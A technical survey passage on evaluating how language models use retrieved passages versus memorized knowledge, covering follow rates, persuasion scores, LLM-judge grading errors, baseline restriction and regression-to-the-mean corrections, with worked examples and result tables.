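The follow rate and the memorization ratio apply only to conflicting passages. Hagström and colleagues use a *binary context utilisation* score that also works for matched and irrelevant ones. An answer scores 1 if it meets the target that Li and colleagues set and 0 otherwise. The target is the answer the passage supports if the passage is matched or conflicting, and the model's own answer from the no-passage run if the passage is irrelevant.

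The average score over many questions measures something different for each kind of passage. It measures ordinary accuracy for matched passages and the follow rate for conflicting ones. For irrelevant passages it measures stability, since a model scores 1 for repeating its earlier answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

A model can score high on stability and still be wrong every time. On the 17 irrelevant samples in DRUID, the fact-checking set, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights repeated its earlier answer 16 times, for a stability score of 94.1%, but was never correct. It had probably answered "None", which the prompt allowed for uncertain cases but fact-checkers never use as a verdict.

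A model can also be correct more often than it keeps its earlier answer. With irrelevant passages from Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights kept its earlier answer 25.3% of the time but was correct 39.0% of the time. The accuracy measure is more lenient, because it accepts any word of the reference answer. Some of the passages may also have helped, and switching to the correct answer lowers a model's stability score. Hagström and colleagues found 244 questions, 14% of those with irrelevant passages, on which at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage. One such passage was just the heading "Scythe", for a question about the grim reaper's weapon.

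A refusal scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. When asked where the television series *The Crossing* was filmed, the 7-billion-weight model answered "Canada" without a passage. When given an irrelevant table about the series, it scored 0 because its answer began with "Information", which looks like the start of a sentence saying that the information was missing.

The label "conflicting" also needs checking, because in DRUID it covers any relevant evidence that does not lead to the fact-checkers' verdict. About 84% of these samples contain insufficient evidence. On those samples, the model scores 1 by answering "None", so a high score on conflicting passages in DRUID mostly shows that a model withholds judgment when it should.

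### Changes in probability

A language model produces an answer by assigning a probability to every possible next token and usually picking the most likely one. The answer then changes only if a different token becomes the most likely, so a passage can shift the probabilities a lot without changing the answer.

Longpre and colleagues found signs of this in cases where the T5 model stuck to the reference answer despite the swapped name. The model was less confident than it had been with the original passage in 63% of these cases on training questions and 76% on news questions. If the swap had made no difference, we would expect about half. If we looked only at final answers, we would count all these cases as pure memory.

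The *continuous context utilisation* score in CUB measures such shifts. Let *P*(*t* | *q*) be the probability of a token *t* when the model sees only the question, and *P*(*t* | *q*, *p*) its probability when the model also has the passage. Then

CCU(*t*) = [*P*(*t* | *q*, *p*) − *P*(*t* | *q*)] / [1 − *P*(*t* | *q*)], if the passage makes *t* more likely;

CCU(*t*) = [*P*(*t* | *q*, *p*) − *P*(*t* | *q*)] / *P*(*t* | *q*), if the passage makes *t* less likely.

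The score is the change divided by the largest possible change in that direction, so it ranges from −1 to 1. For matched and conflicting passages, *t* is the first token of the answer that the passage supports. For irrelevant passages, *t* is the first token of the model's earlier answer.

Hagström and colleagues give examples from Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. When asked to complete "The White Stripes originated in", the model gave "Detroit" a probability of 0.53 without a passage and 0.99 with a matched passage. Its answer was "Detroit" both times, but the continuous score was 0.99. For a false claim that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer, the model answered "False" both without a passage and with one that provided insufficient evidence. The binary score was 0, because the correct answer given the passage was "None". But the passage raised the probability of "None"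 from about 0.16 to 0.25, so the continuous score was 0.11.

The score can also penalize a harmless change in the answer. Given an irrelevant sentence about a Japanese comic, the model completed the White Stripes sentence with "Michigan" instead of "Detroit" and scored −0.97, although Detroit is in Michigan. Because the score is relative, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 also counts as much as a rise from 0 to 0.5.

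Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, look at the probabilities of all the answers together. They object that the memorization ratio gives a single number for a whole model and applies only when passage and memory disagree. Their *persuasion score* belongs to a particular passage *p* and question *q*:

ψ(*p*, *q*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *q*, *p*) · log [*P*(*a* | *q*, *p*) / *P*(*a* | *q*)],

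summed over all possible answers *a*. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the passage leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. In the formal definition, *P*(*a* | *q*) is an average over a collection of passages and does not come from a run without one.

Suppose that, on average, a model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.9 and "Taiwan" 0.1. A passage that shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4 has a persuasion score of about 0.31, even though the model still answers "Germany". A passage that shifts them to 0.1 and 0.9 has a score of about 1.76.

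The *susceptibility score* belongs to the question. It is the average persuasion score over all the passages, weighted by how likely each passage is:

χ(*q*) = Σ *P*(*p*) · ψ(*p*, *q*).

One measure of reliance is how much knowing the passage reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. A score of 0 means the model's distribution of answers is the same whichever passage it receives. The score is highest when the passage fully determines the answer.

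Du and colleagues tested both scores on Pythia, a family of open models, with 122 kinds of question about real and invented people, places and things. They expected persuasion scores to be higher when the model gave the passage's answer than when it did not. This held for 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 open questions, as one would expect if what a model learned in training reduces the passage's influence.

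Susceptibility and the memorization ratio were only loosely related. Questions with a high ratio had low susceptibility, but questions with a low ratio could have high or low susceptibility. Du and colleagues attribute this to how confident the model was before it saw the passage. A model that was nearly guessing can switch answers after a small influence from the passage, whereas one that was sure needs a large influence. The ratio counts both switches as following the passage.

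Neither score records the direction of the change. A passage can score equally high whether it makes the model more confident in the answer it learned in training, switches it to a different answer, or makes it produce nonsense. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) address this in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* with a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures how far the passage moves the model's probabilities towards a chosen answer. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves.

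The *contextual loss ratio* also concerns one chosen answer. It comes from Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *CoffeQA*, who needed conflicting passages as training examples for teaching a small model to imitate a larger one. Before using a passage, they checked how much it affected the larger model:

contextual loss ratio = *L*(substitute | *q*, *p*) / *L*(substitute | *q*).

Here *L* is the model's loss on the substitute answer, which is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, a passage that raises the substitute's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 has a ratio of about 0.15, and one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.5 has a ratio of about 0.76. The model might give the substitute in both cases, but in the second it was already close to doing so without the passage.

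Kehelella and Dutta therefore require more than a correct substitute answer to conclude that the model used the passage. They divide the loss ratio by a measure of how well the model's answer matches the substitute and keep only passages with a low result. This catches cases where the model would have given the substitute answer anyway, which a follow rate counts as successes.

All these scores require access to the model's probabilities. Hagström and colleagues could not compute the continuous score for GPT-4.1 or Command A because the companies don't provide those probabilities. An experimenter can estimate them by asking the same question many times, but Du and colleagues found that this took too much computation even for small models, so they used only the probabilities for the next token. This approximation can't distinguish answers that start with the same token, such as "New York"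 and "New Jersey". It also doesn't suit models that write out their reasoning first, since their next token is not the start of an answer.

### Errors in scoring

Every count described so far depends on the scorer recognizing reference and substitute answers. Exact match, the traditional method, compares the model's answer with the expected one after ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. In the sample of 40 "other" answers, it had rejected "the astros" for the Houston Astros and "Amsterdam" for New Amsterdam. Three of the rejected answers were forms of the reference answer and five were forms of the substitute, so in this sample the errors made the model appear to follow the passage slightly less often than it did.

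A more lenient method gives partial credit for shared words. Kehelella and Dutta use token-level F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer with the share of the expected words that the model gave. "Astros" then scores 0.67 against "Houston Astros". But wrong answers can also get credit, as when "New Jersey" scores 0.5 against "New York". CUB judges an answer by its first token, so a model that said "New Zealand" when the passage said "New York City" would get full marks for following the passage.

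String matching works poorly on answers of a sentence or more, so many researchers now ask a language model to judge them. The judge receives the question, the expected answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. To count how often the model gives the substitute answer, the experimenter gives the judge the substitute as the expected answer. Like the model under test, the judge then receives text that contradicts its own memory.

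Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges in this position on four question sets. For each question, they took the original reference answer and a swapped one, and had GPT-4o write a sentence giving each. People checked the swaps and the sentences. Each judge saw all four combinations of expected answer and written sentence. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the sentence when it matches the expected answer and reject it otherwise, whichever answer is true.

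The worst errors came when both the expected answer and the sentence were swapped, so that they agreed with each other but not with the judge's memory. On questions from Natural Questions with randomly chosen swaps, the judges accepted these matching sentences at very different rates:

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.6% |

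The correct rate is 100% throughout. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the expected answer and the sentence named the actor Bing Russell. The judge reasoned that the enemy should be Shere Khan and marked the sentence wrong.

Such errors look like reliance on memory by the model under test. Suppose Model B gave 800 substitute answers and 200 reference answers, and GPT-4o judged them with the error rates Lee and colleagues found for random swaps. GPT-4o would accept about 214 of the substitute answers. It would accept about 189 of the reference answers, because it accepts 94.5% of matching sentences when the expected answer is the true one. Model B's follow rate would appear to be 21% instead of 80%, and its memorization ratio would appear to be 0.47 instead of 0.2.

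Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the judge's memory is the cause. When the swapped answer was a wrong one already in the judge's memory, the difference in accuracy between original and swapped references nearly disappeared. The difference was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which models are likely to have learned less firmly. Using such a judge could therefore make models appear to rely on memory for well-established facts more than they do, because the judge sometimes grades from its own memory.

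Better prompts help only partly. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on Natural Questions was 37.3 percentage points lower with randomly swapped references than with the original ones. Telling it to rely solely on the supplied reference reduced the gap to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason before deciding increased the gap to 40.3 points for random swaps, although it helped with plausible swaps. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

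Judges trained to reason do much better on matching sentences, but some wrongly accept sentences that don't match. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen-3 accepted 96.2% of the sentences that matched a randomly swapped reference. It also wrongly accepted 29.3% of the sentences that gave the original answer, and 76% of them on science questions. In a reliance test, a judge that made this error would count answers from memory as answers from the passage. GPT-5 made it 7.4% of the time on Natural Questions.

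An experimenter can reduce the judge's errors by using string matching first and sending only the unmatched answers to the judge. If a model copies "Taiwan" from the passage, its answer is then marked correct without the judge. The experimenter also needs to test the judge on conflicting items, using sentences that give the substitute and others that give the reference answer. High agreement with human graders on ordinary questions is not enough, because GPT-4o was over 96% accurate with the original references and still made errors with substituted ones.

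## Why results are restricted to questions answered correctly in a baseline

Even perfect scoring doesn't show why a model got a question wrong. Suppose a model receives the passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan, and it answers "Japan". The conflict between the passage and the model's memory may have caused the error. Or the model may read so poorly that it would have answered "Japan" with the original passage too, in which case the false statement had nothing to do with the error.

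Researchers try to separate these cases by first running each question in a baseline, then analyzing only the questions the model answered correctly there. Longpre and colleagues used the unaltered passage as the baseline.

### From a changed answer to its cause

The argument for this rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can fail on a changed passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the change. The question may be ambiguous, the dataset's reference answer may be wrong, the model may phrase its answer in a way that the scoring program rejects, or it may be bad at finding facts in a text.
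2. If the model gives the reference answer when it has the matched passage, these explanations become unlikely for that question.
3. The second run uses the same model, question and instructions, and differs only in the passage.
4. So if the answer changes, the change of passage is probably the reason.

Restricting results to questions answered correctly in a baseline helps remove faulty questions. Suppose a dataset wrongly lists 1918 as the year the United States entered World War I. A model that reads "April 6, 1917" in the passage and answers "1917" is marked wrong, and it would also be marked wrong if it gave that answer with an irrelevant passage. The baseline removes this question, which would otherwise count as a failure in every setting.

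Passing the baseline is weaker evidence against poor reading, because a model can pass without reading the passage. If it learned about the war in training, it can answer "Germany" without using the passage. Success with the matched passage is strong evidence of reading only for questions that the model can't answer without the passage.

The third premise depends on how well the experimenter edited the passage. The baseline run uses the original text, so it can't reveal mistakes introduced by the editing. In *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked whether each of 1,000 edited passages supported the substitute answer, preserved the relation being tested, read fluently and didn't give away the reference answer. Only 88.1% met all four criteria. The faulty edits had little effect on the study's comparison of two instructions, where the difference was 12.3 percentage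 points on all the edits and 12.8 on the sound ones.

The conclusion is only probable because some models generate text partly at random, so their answers can change even when the prompt stays the same.

### Conditional rates

A rate computed only on items that met a stated condition is a conditional rate. Two conditions matter most here. Let *M* be the set of questions that the model answers correctly with the matched passage, and *K* the set that it answers correctly with no passage:

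*M* = {*q* : *a*(*q*, matched passage) = reference answer}

*K* = {*q* : *a*(*q*) = reference answer}

The questions in *K* are the model's known items. For any set *B* of questions,

follow rate on *B* = (questions in *B* that get the substitute answer under the conflicting passage) / (questions in *B*)

retention rate on *B* = (questions in *B* that still get the reference answer under the changed passage) / (questions in *B*).

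A retention rate only makes sense if the model answered the questions in *B* correctly in a baseline, so *B* has to be *M*, *K* or a part of one of them. Longpre and colleagues computed their results on *M*. Many later papers use *K*, and the two sets can give very different figures for the same answers.

### What the matched baseline leaves open

A correct answer with the matched passage doesn't establish that the model has the fact in memory, because it may have taken the answer from the passage.

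A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right with matched passages. The no-passage run shows that 490 of these 900 are known items and 410 are not. With conflicting passages, its answers are:

| Questions | Number | Substitute | Reference | Other | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right with matched passage, known | 490 | 330 | 130 | 30 | 67% |
| Right with matched passage, not known | 410 | 390 | 5 | 15 | 95% |
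| All right with matched passage | 900 | 720 | 135 | 45 | 80% |
| Wrong with matched passage | 100 | 10 | – | – | 10% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 730 | – | – | 73% |

Without restriction, the follow rate is 73%. Restricting it to *M* removes 100 questions that the model was failing anyway and raises the rate to 80%, which is a fair estimate of how often the model takes an answer from a passage when it can handle the question.

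The 80% rate overstates how often the model abandons a correct remembered answer, because 390 of the 720 substitute answers came from questions the model had not answered correctly without a passage. On the known questions, the rate is 67%. The memorization ratio changes even more in relative terms, from 16% on all 900 questions to 28% on the known ones.

The 80% is a weighted average of the other two rates:

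follow rate on *M* = (490/900) × 67% + (410/900) × 95% = 80%.

The overall follow rate is weighted by the shares of known and unknown items, so it depends on how many questions the model answers correctly in the baseline. If the follow rates stay at 67% for known items and 95% for unknown ones, a model that answers 200 of the 900 questions correctly has an overall rate of 89%, and one that answers 800 correctly has a rate of 70%. A reader who saw only these two overall rates might conclude that the first model relies on passages more, although both models have the same follow rates for known and unknown items.

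Real question sets vary at least this much in the share of questions a model can answer without a passage. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions by whether the model could answer them alone and whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. The passages contained the answer for 2,329 questions from Natural Questions, and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights could answer only 204 of these (9%) alone. On TriviaQA, the version with 13 billion weights could answer 57% alone. If the matched baseline were the only restriction, the follow rate would mostly describe questions the model could not answer alone in the first case, and questions it could in the second.

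The difference in follow rates between known and unknown items is realistic too. Lai and Huang's figures for DeepSeek-V3 imply that it gave the false answer for about 63% of known items, compared with 91.6% of unknown ones.

Some models follow a passage almost regardless of what they know. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a one-sentence false statement before each question and used Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to how well a model would know the subject. Four of the models followed the statement at least 94% of the time for the most viewed subjects and at least 96.7% of the time for the least viewed. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed it 94.7% of the time for the least viewed subjects but 72.0% for the most viewed. For the other four, restricting the results to questions answered correctly in a baseline would probably have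 changed little, but the experimenter could not have known that without checking.

### Missing memory that looks like distraction

The matched baseline is even more misleading when the new passage is irrelevant. Suppose the model in the example, given irrelevant passages, still answers 440 of the 490 known items correctly, and 10 of the 410 unknown ones. Its retention rate on *M* is then 450 out of 900, or 50%, so irrelevant text appears to make the model get half of the items wrong.

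On the known items, however, the retention rate is 90%. Of the 450 answers that the model lost, 400 were to questions that it had never been able to answer alone. Its only source for them was the matched passage, and the experimenter took that away. Only the other 50 can count as distraction. (The 10 unknown items that it still got right may be lucky guesses, or facts that the model has in memory but did not produce in the no-passage run.)

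Comparing total scores has the opposite fault and can make distraction look smaller than it is. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights got 64.5% of questions from the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam right with no passage and 62.2% right with irrelevant passages. Yet with irrelevant passages it kept only 83.6% of the answers it had got right without them, a loss of more than 10% of all the questions. About 8% of all the questions must therefore have changed from wrong to right, either because the model guessed or because the passages were not completely irrelevant. Counting the questions answered correctly in the baseline separately shows both the losses and the gains, which nearly cancel out in the total.

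### Which baseline for which question

The matched baseline is the right one for testing whether a model can take answers from text. It removes faulty questions and those the model can't handle, but keeps the rest whether or not the model could already answer them without the passage. For someone who plans to give a model updated documents, the relevant figure is the 80% in the example, or the 95% if the documents will mostly cover subjects absent from the model's training data.

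If the aim is to find out whether a passage overrides or disturbs what the model knows, the experimenter needs the no-passage baseline. Only that run provides evidence that there was something to override. This is the reason for the *parametric override rate*, which comes from *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*:

parametric override rate = (known items that the model gets wrong with the supplied passages) / (known items).

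It equals 1 minus the retention rate on *K*. Any wrong answer counts, whether or not the false passages support it.

The results also show why the no-passage baseline is not enough by itself. GPT-4o answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly without a passage. When it received three false passages, it got 42 of those 74 wrong, an override rate of 0.568. With three passages that were supposed to be correct, it still got 28 wrong, a rate of 0.378, so the first rate alone is not strong evidence that false text displaces correct memories. For Llama 3.1, the rates were 0.563 with false passages and 0.417 with supposedly correct ones.

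A search program had picked the "correct" passages from Wikipedia, and some may have lacked the answer. Whatever caused the 28 errors with these passages, they mean we can't blame all 42 errors with the false passages on false statements. The obvious remedy is to drop those 28 questions and look only at the 46 that GPT-4o got right both alone and with the correct passages. We can't tell from the published totals how many of these it got wrong with the false passages. The number could be anywhere from 14 (30%), if all 28 earlier errors recurred, to 42 (91%), if none did. Finding the actual figure requires comparing all three runs question by question.

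Zhou and colleagues also use the no-passage baseline, but they count an error only if the model gives the substitute answer without also giving the reference answer. Their *misleading rate* is therefore a follow rate on *K*. They note that a model may answer a question correctly without a passage but incorrectly with the unedited passage, and they report comparisons with the unedited passage separately. They also publish the size of *K* for each model on their medical questions. Of 1,000 questions from the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly without a passage and Mistral 7B answered 541. When the prompt allowed the models to overrule the documents, their misleading rates were 9.8% and 26.8%. Both rates measure the loss of correct answers, so Mistral's rate excludes the 459 questions it could not answer alone.

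A full account needs both baselines, which divide the questions into four groups:

| | Right with no passage | Wrong with no passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with matched passage** | Tests whether a changed passage overrides or disturbs memory | Tests reading, with little help from memory |
| **Wrong with matched passage** | A correct passage did harm, or was faulty | The question, the scoring or the model's ability is in doubt |

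Most studies of conflict concentrate on the top left group. The bottom left group, which includes GPT-4o's 28 errors, is also worth examining. In this group, the model answers correctly alone but fails when given a correct passage, so no false statement caused the errors.

### Splitting results by both sources

A related split sorts the test cases by whether the model's memory is right and whether the supplied passage is right. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* uses it to evaluate a training method. The researchers trained the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They added questions without passages to the ordinary training, which always supplied a passage, and also rewarded the model for keeping its own correct answers when a passage was present.

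On one set of questions, accuracy under the two versions was:

| Memory | Passage | Ordinary training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 46.5% | 79.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.4% | 22.6% |
| All cases | | 55.6% | 65.4% |

The last row alone shows only that the new method is about ten points better. The split shows that the model improved most at resisting false passages and became slightly worse at accepting corrections. In a system whose documents are nearly always true, that loss could outweigh the gain.

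The row in which both sources are wrong provides a check on the labels. If the model's memory and the passage both lacked the right answer, accuracy should be close to zero, but under the new method it was 22.6%. Either the model already knew some answers that it didn't give in the no-passage run, or the training made its knowledge easier to recall. If the first explanation is right, some items in the other "memory wrong" row are also mislabeled, and a small share of the correct answers credited to the passage in that row came from memory.

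The split also explains why scores on all questions can understate a model's ability to resist false passages. Before any of this training, the same model got only 13.5% of one set of questions right when given false passages, but it got only 25.9% right with no passage. On the questions it got right with no passage, it scored 32.5% when given false ones. That is still a poor result, since it lost about two thirds of its correct answers, but the 13.5% figure also counts questions that it got wrong even without a passage.

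The split in *Divide-Then-Align* looks similar but has a different second dimension. Its passages come from a retriever, and the researchers recorded whether they contained the answer, so a failed retrieval leaves the model with unhelpful text and not necessarily with a false claim. Two of the measures they define on this split are conditional rates:

denoise rate = (correct answers) / (questions), where only memory holds the answer

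context utilization rate = (correct answers) / (questions), where only the passages hold the answer.

The denoise rate is the share of questions a model answered correctly in the baseline that it still answers correctly when given an unhelpful passage. The context utilization rate measures how well the model uses a passage on questions where its memory offers little help, which avoids the weakness in the second premise above. When neither memory nor the passage holds the answer, the researchers count "I don't know" as correct.

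### Stricter tests of what a model knows

All these splits rely on the no-passage run to identify what a model knows, but one correct answer is weak evidence. The model may have guessed, or it may answer correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

Asking each baseline question several times helps exclude questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. If a model answers a question correctly on half of its attempts, the question has a 50% chance of being counted as known after a single attempt. If the experimenter asks five times and requires at least four correct answers, that question passes only 19% of the time, while a question that the model answers correctly on 90% of attempts passes 92% of the time. *Divide-Then-Align* applies a threshold of this kind to repeated answers.

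Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, kept a multiple-choice question only if all five models answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without the conflicting text. Of 142 suitable questions in psychology, economics and health, 86 passed. When the models then received a document arguing for a wrong option, they chose that option more often than not. So the tendency to follow false passages doesn't depend on including questions the models answered unreliably. Such a strict test leaves fewer questions, and probably easier ones.

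*ParamMute* (2025) describes a test that puts each question to the model five times and keeps the question if any one answer appears at least three times. This removes questions the model answers inconsistently, but keeps those on which it repeats the same mistake. The test suits experiments on whether a passage can change the model's own answer, right or wrong. An experimenter who wants only questions the model answers correctly still has to compare the repeated answer with the reference answer.

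Another approach is to ask the model to confirm its answer. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, first had each model answer without tools or documents and give a short justification. They then showed the model its answer and asked whether it stood by it. They did this for three sets of hard research tasks, GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp, and the results depended heavily on the model and on the questions. Some of the figures for BrowseComp and MoNaCo were:

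| Model | Question set | Answers given | Confirmed | Confirmed and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp | 1,223 | 58 | 7 |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | BrowseComp | 1,050 | 955 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | MoNaCo | 689 | 569 | 308 |

GPT-5 rejected nearly all of its own answers on BrowseComp, so a test that counted every answer as a belief would have produced badly wrong results. But the much smaller Nemotron model confirmed 91% of its answers, almost all of them false. Asking a model to confirm its answers therefore filters out guesses only if the model can identify them.

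The researchers wanted cases in which a model is confidently wrong, so they built their conflict set from the confirmed wrong answers. A study of whether false passages override correct answers from memory would instead need the questions in the last column of the table, of which there are seven for GPT-5 on BrowseComp.

For simpler factual questions, the same researchers asked each question twice, once open-ended and once as multiple choice, and kept a question only if the two answers agreed. GPT-5 gave matching answers to 50 of 100 questions and inconsistent answers to 21. It did not answer the multiple-choice version of the other 29. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable answer in either format to any of 500 questions, and Sun and colleagues classified all of them as "no knowledge". Such a capable model probably knew some of the answers but declined to give them or replied in a form that the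 software could not read. A strict test can exclude a model for reasons unrelated to memory, so the no-passage run needs the same checks on prompts and scoring as any other run.

The knowledge test can also affect the behaviour that the experimenter wants to measure. Jeripity Venkata compared two ways of presenting the same false statement. When the prompt contained only the question and the statement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the statement came later in a conversation that already contained the model's own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The later message also began with a notice that a new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not account for the whole drop. Running the knowledge test in a separate conversation keeps the model's earlier answer out of the prompt that contains the conflicting passage.

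## What the restriction costs, and how to repair it

Restricting results to questions that a model answered correctly in a baseline makes it easier to say why an answer changed. But a model can guess correctly in the baseline and then get the same question wrong when given a passage, and the restricted results count this as a loss even if the passage didn't cause it.

### Questions that pass by luck

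Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with matched passages. It always gets 600 of them right, and it gets each of the other 400 right half the time. A baseline run therefore gives about 800 correct answers, 600 from the first group and about 200 from the second. The experimenter keeps only these 800 questions and runs the model on them again with the same passages. The model gets the 600 right again, but only about 100 of the other 200. The retention rate is about 700 out of 800, an apparent loss of 12.5%. If the second run had used irrelevant passages, most readers would have attributed this loss to them.

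The model's accuracy has not changed. On a rerun, it would also get about 100 of the 200 discarded questions right, so its total would still be about 800.

If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model answers question *i* correctly, the expected retention rate in an identical rerun is

Σ *p*ᵢ² / Σ *p*ᵢ,

because a question has to come out right once to enter the set and again to stay in it. The rate is 100% only if the model gets every question in the set right every time.

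Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. Two remedies from health research also work for language models. The same paper warns that people can mistake the effect for the benefit of a health programme, and recommends looking at periods with no programme. For trials of pain treatments, where a patient may happen to start during a flare-up, *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests assessing patients several times before treatment.

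If the baseline is run five times and only questions with at least four correct answers are kept, about 75 of the 400 uncertain questions pass, and the model gets 5.6% of the kept questions wrong on an identical rerun instead of 12.5%. Requiring five correct answers reduces this to about 1%.

Repetition also helps separate real changes from chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of Llama the same 2,000 questions ten times each and used the repeated answers to identify changes larger than chance would explain. When each version was run only once, the results differed on 329 questions, but 83 of these (25%) had not reliably changed. The single runs also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

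A strict threshold excludes uncertain questions, which are often the ones that respond most to new text. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had a user disagree with models' answers to moral questions. The disagreement changed answers about 40 percentage points more often on questions where the model had been divided over 21 earlier attempts than on questions where all 21 had agreed. Dropping the uncertain questions removes many real losses along with the false ones.

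### Rerunning the baseline

The alternative is to keep the uncertain questions and measure how many answers change in an identical rerun. Suppose the model gets 620 of the 800 kept questions right with irrelevant passages, a loss of 22.5%. The loss in an identical rerun is 12.5%, so the irrelevant passages account for about ten percentage points of that loss.

Huang and Zhang ran an equivalent control by deleting the user's line of disagreement and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Even without that line, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time on some arithmetic questions. A flip rate with no control would have counted all of these changes as giving in to the user.

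Such a control can reverse a comparison between models. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. They put 1,700 questions to each model eight times in the original order and eight times in varying orders, and counted a correct first answer as lost if the model got the question wrong in any later request. GLM-5.3-Flash lost 42.1% of its correct answers when the order stayed the same and 48.0% when it varied, a difference of 5.9 points. Jev 1.13, which picks from the supplied options without writing an answer, lost 9.2% and 27.0%, a difference of 17.8 points. Varying the order therefore added more losses for Jev, even though GLM lost more answers in total.

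An identical rerun is a weak control for a model whose answers hardly vary. Many experimenters set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that small rounding errors can change answers even then. But when they repeated a run of Llama 3.1 on 25,282 test questions, only 1.31% of the scores changed.

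However, an answer that never varies may still depend on details that should not matter. One of the Jev imitations that Song and colleagues tested chose the same option in all eight identical requests on every question, yet it lost 23.2% of its correct answers when the options changed places. For a model like this, a better control is a matched passage with a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase or one of Longpre and colleagues' alias swaps, which changed a name but not the facts. If the model loses no more correct answers with irrelevant passages than with the edited ones, there is little reason to think that the missing information caused the loss.

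Both controls require separate answers for selecting the questions and for computing the baseline score. With 20 baseline answers per question, an experimenter can use ten to select the questions and the other ten to measure how well the model does on them.

### An experiment with meaningless text

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured the effect of irrelevant text without selecting on a single correct answer. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters, and removed any that resembled common English words. They assembled ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from these pseudo-words and placed them before questions from four sets. These texts are an extreme form of irrelevant passage because they contain no facts or names to copy.

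Each of eight models answered up to 500 questions per set. For every question, they collected 20 answers without added text and two answers with each of the ten texts, so both conditions had 20 answers. If *s*ᵢ₀ is the probability of a correct answer to question *i* without added text and *s*ᵢⱼ the probability with text *j*, the change for that question is

Δᵢ = (1/10) Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ − *s*ᵢ₀.

The average of Δᵢ over all *N* questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. *Instability* is the average size of the change, whichever direction it goes:

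instability = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the tenth of questions that lost most:

worst-tail degradation = −(1/*m*) Σ Δᵢ, summed over the *m* questions with the lowest Δᵢ,

where *m* is *N*/10, rounded up.

Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect. Two sets of 20 answers to the same question rarely contain the same number of correct ones, and taking the worst tenth would select the questions whose scores fell most by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor by simulation. They drew both the "baseline" and the "added text" answers from the 20 answers given without text, computed both measures, and averaged over 1,000 repetitions. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the worst-tail degradation was 36.8 points and its noise floor was 10.6, which leaves 26.2. The instability was 6.7 with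 a floor of 2.1, which leaves 4.6.

After this correction, some of the results were as follows, with baseline accuracy in percent and the other columns in percentage points:

| Model | Question set | Baseline accuracy | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
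| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

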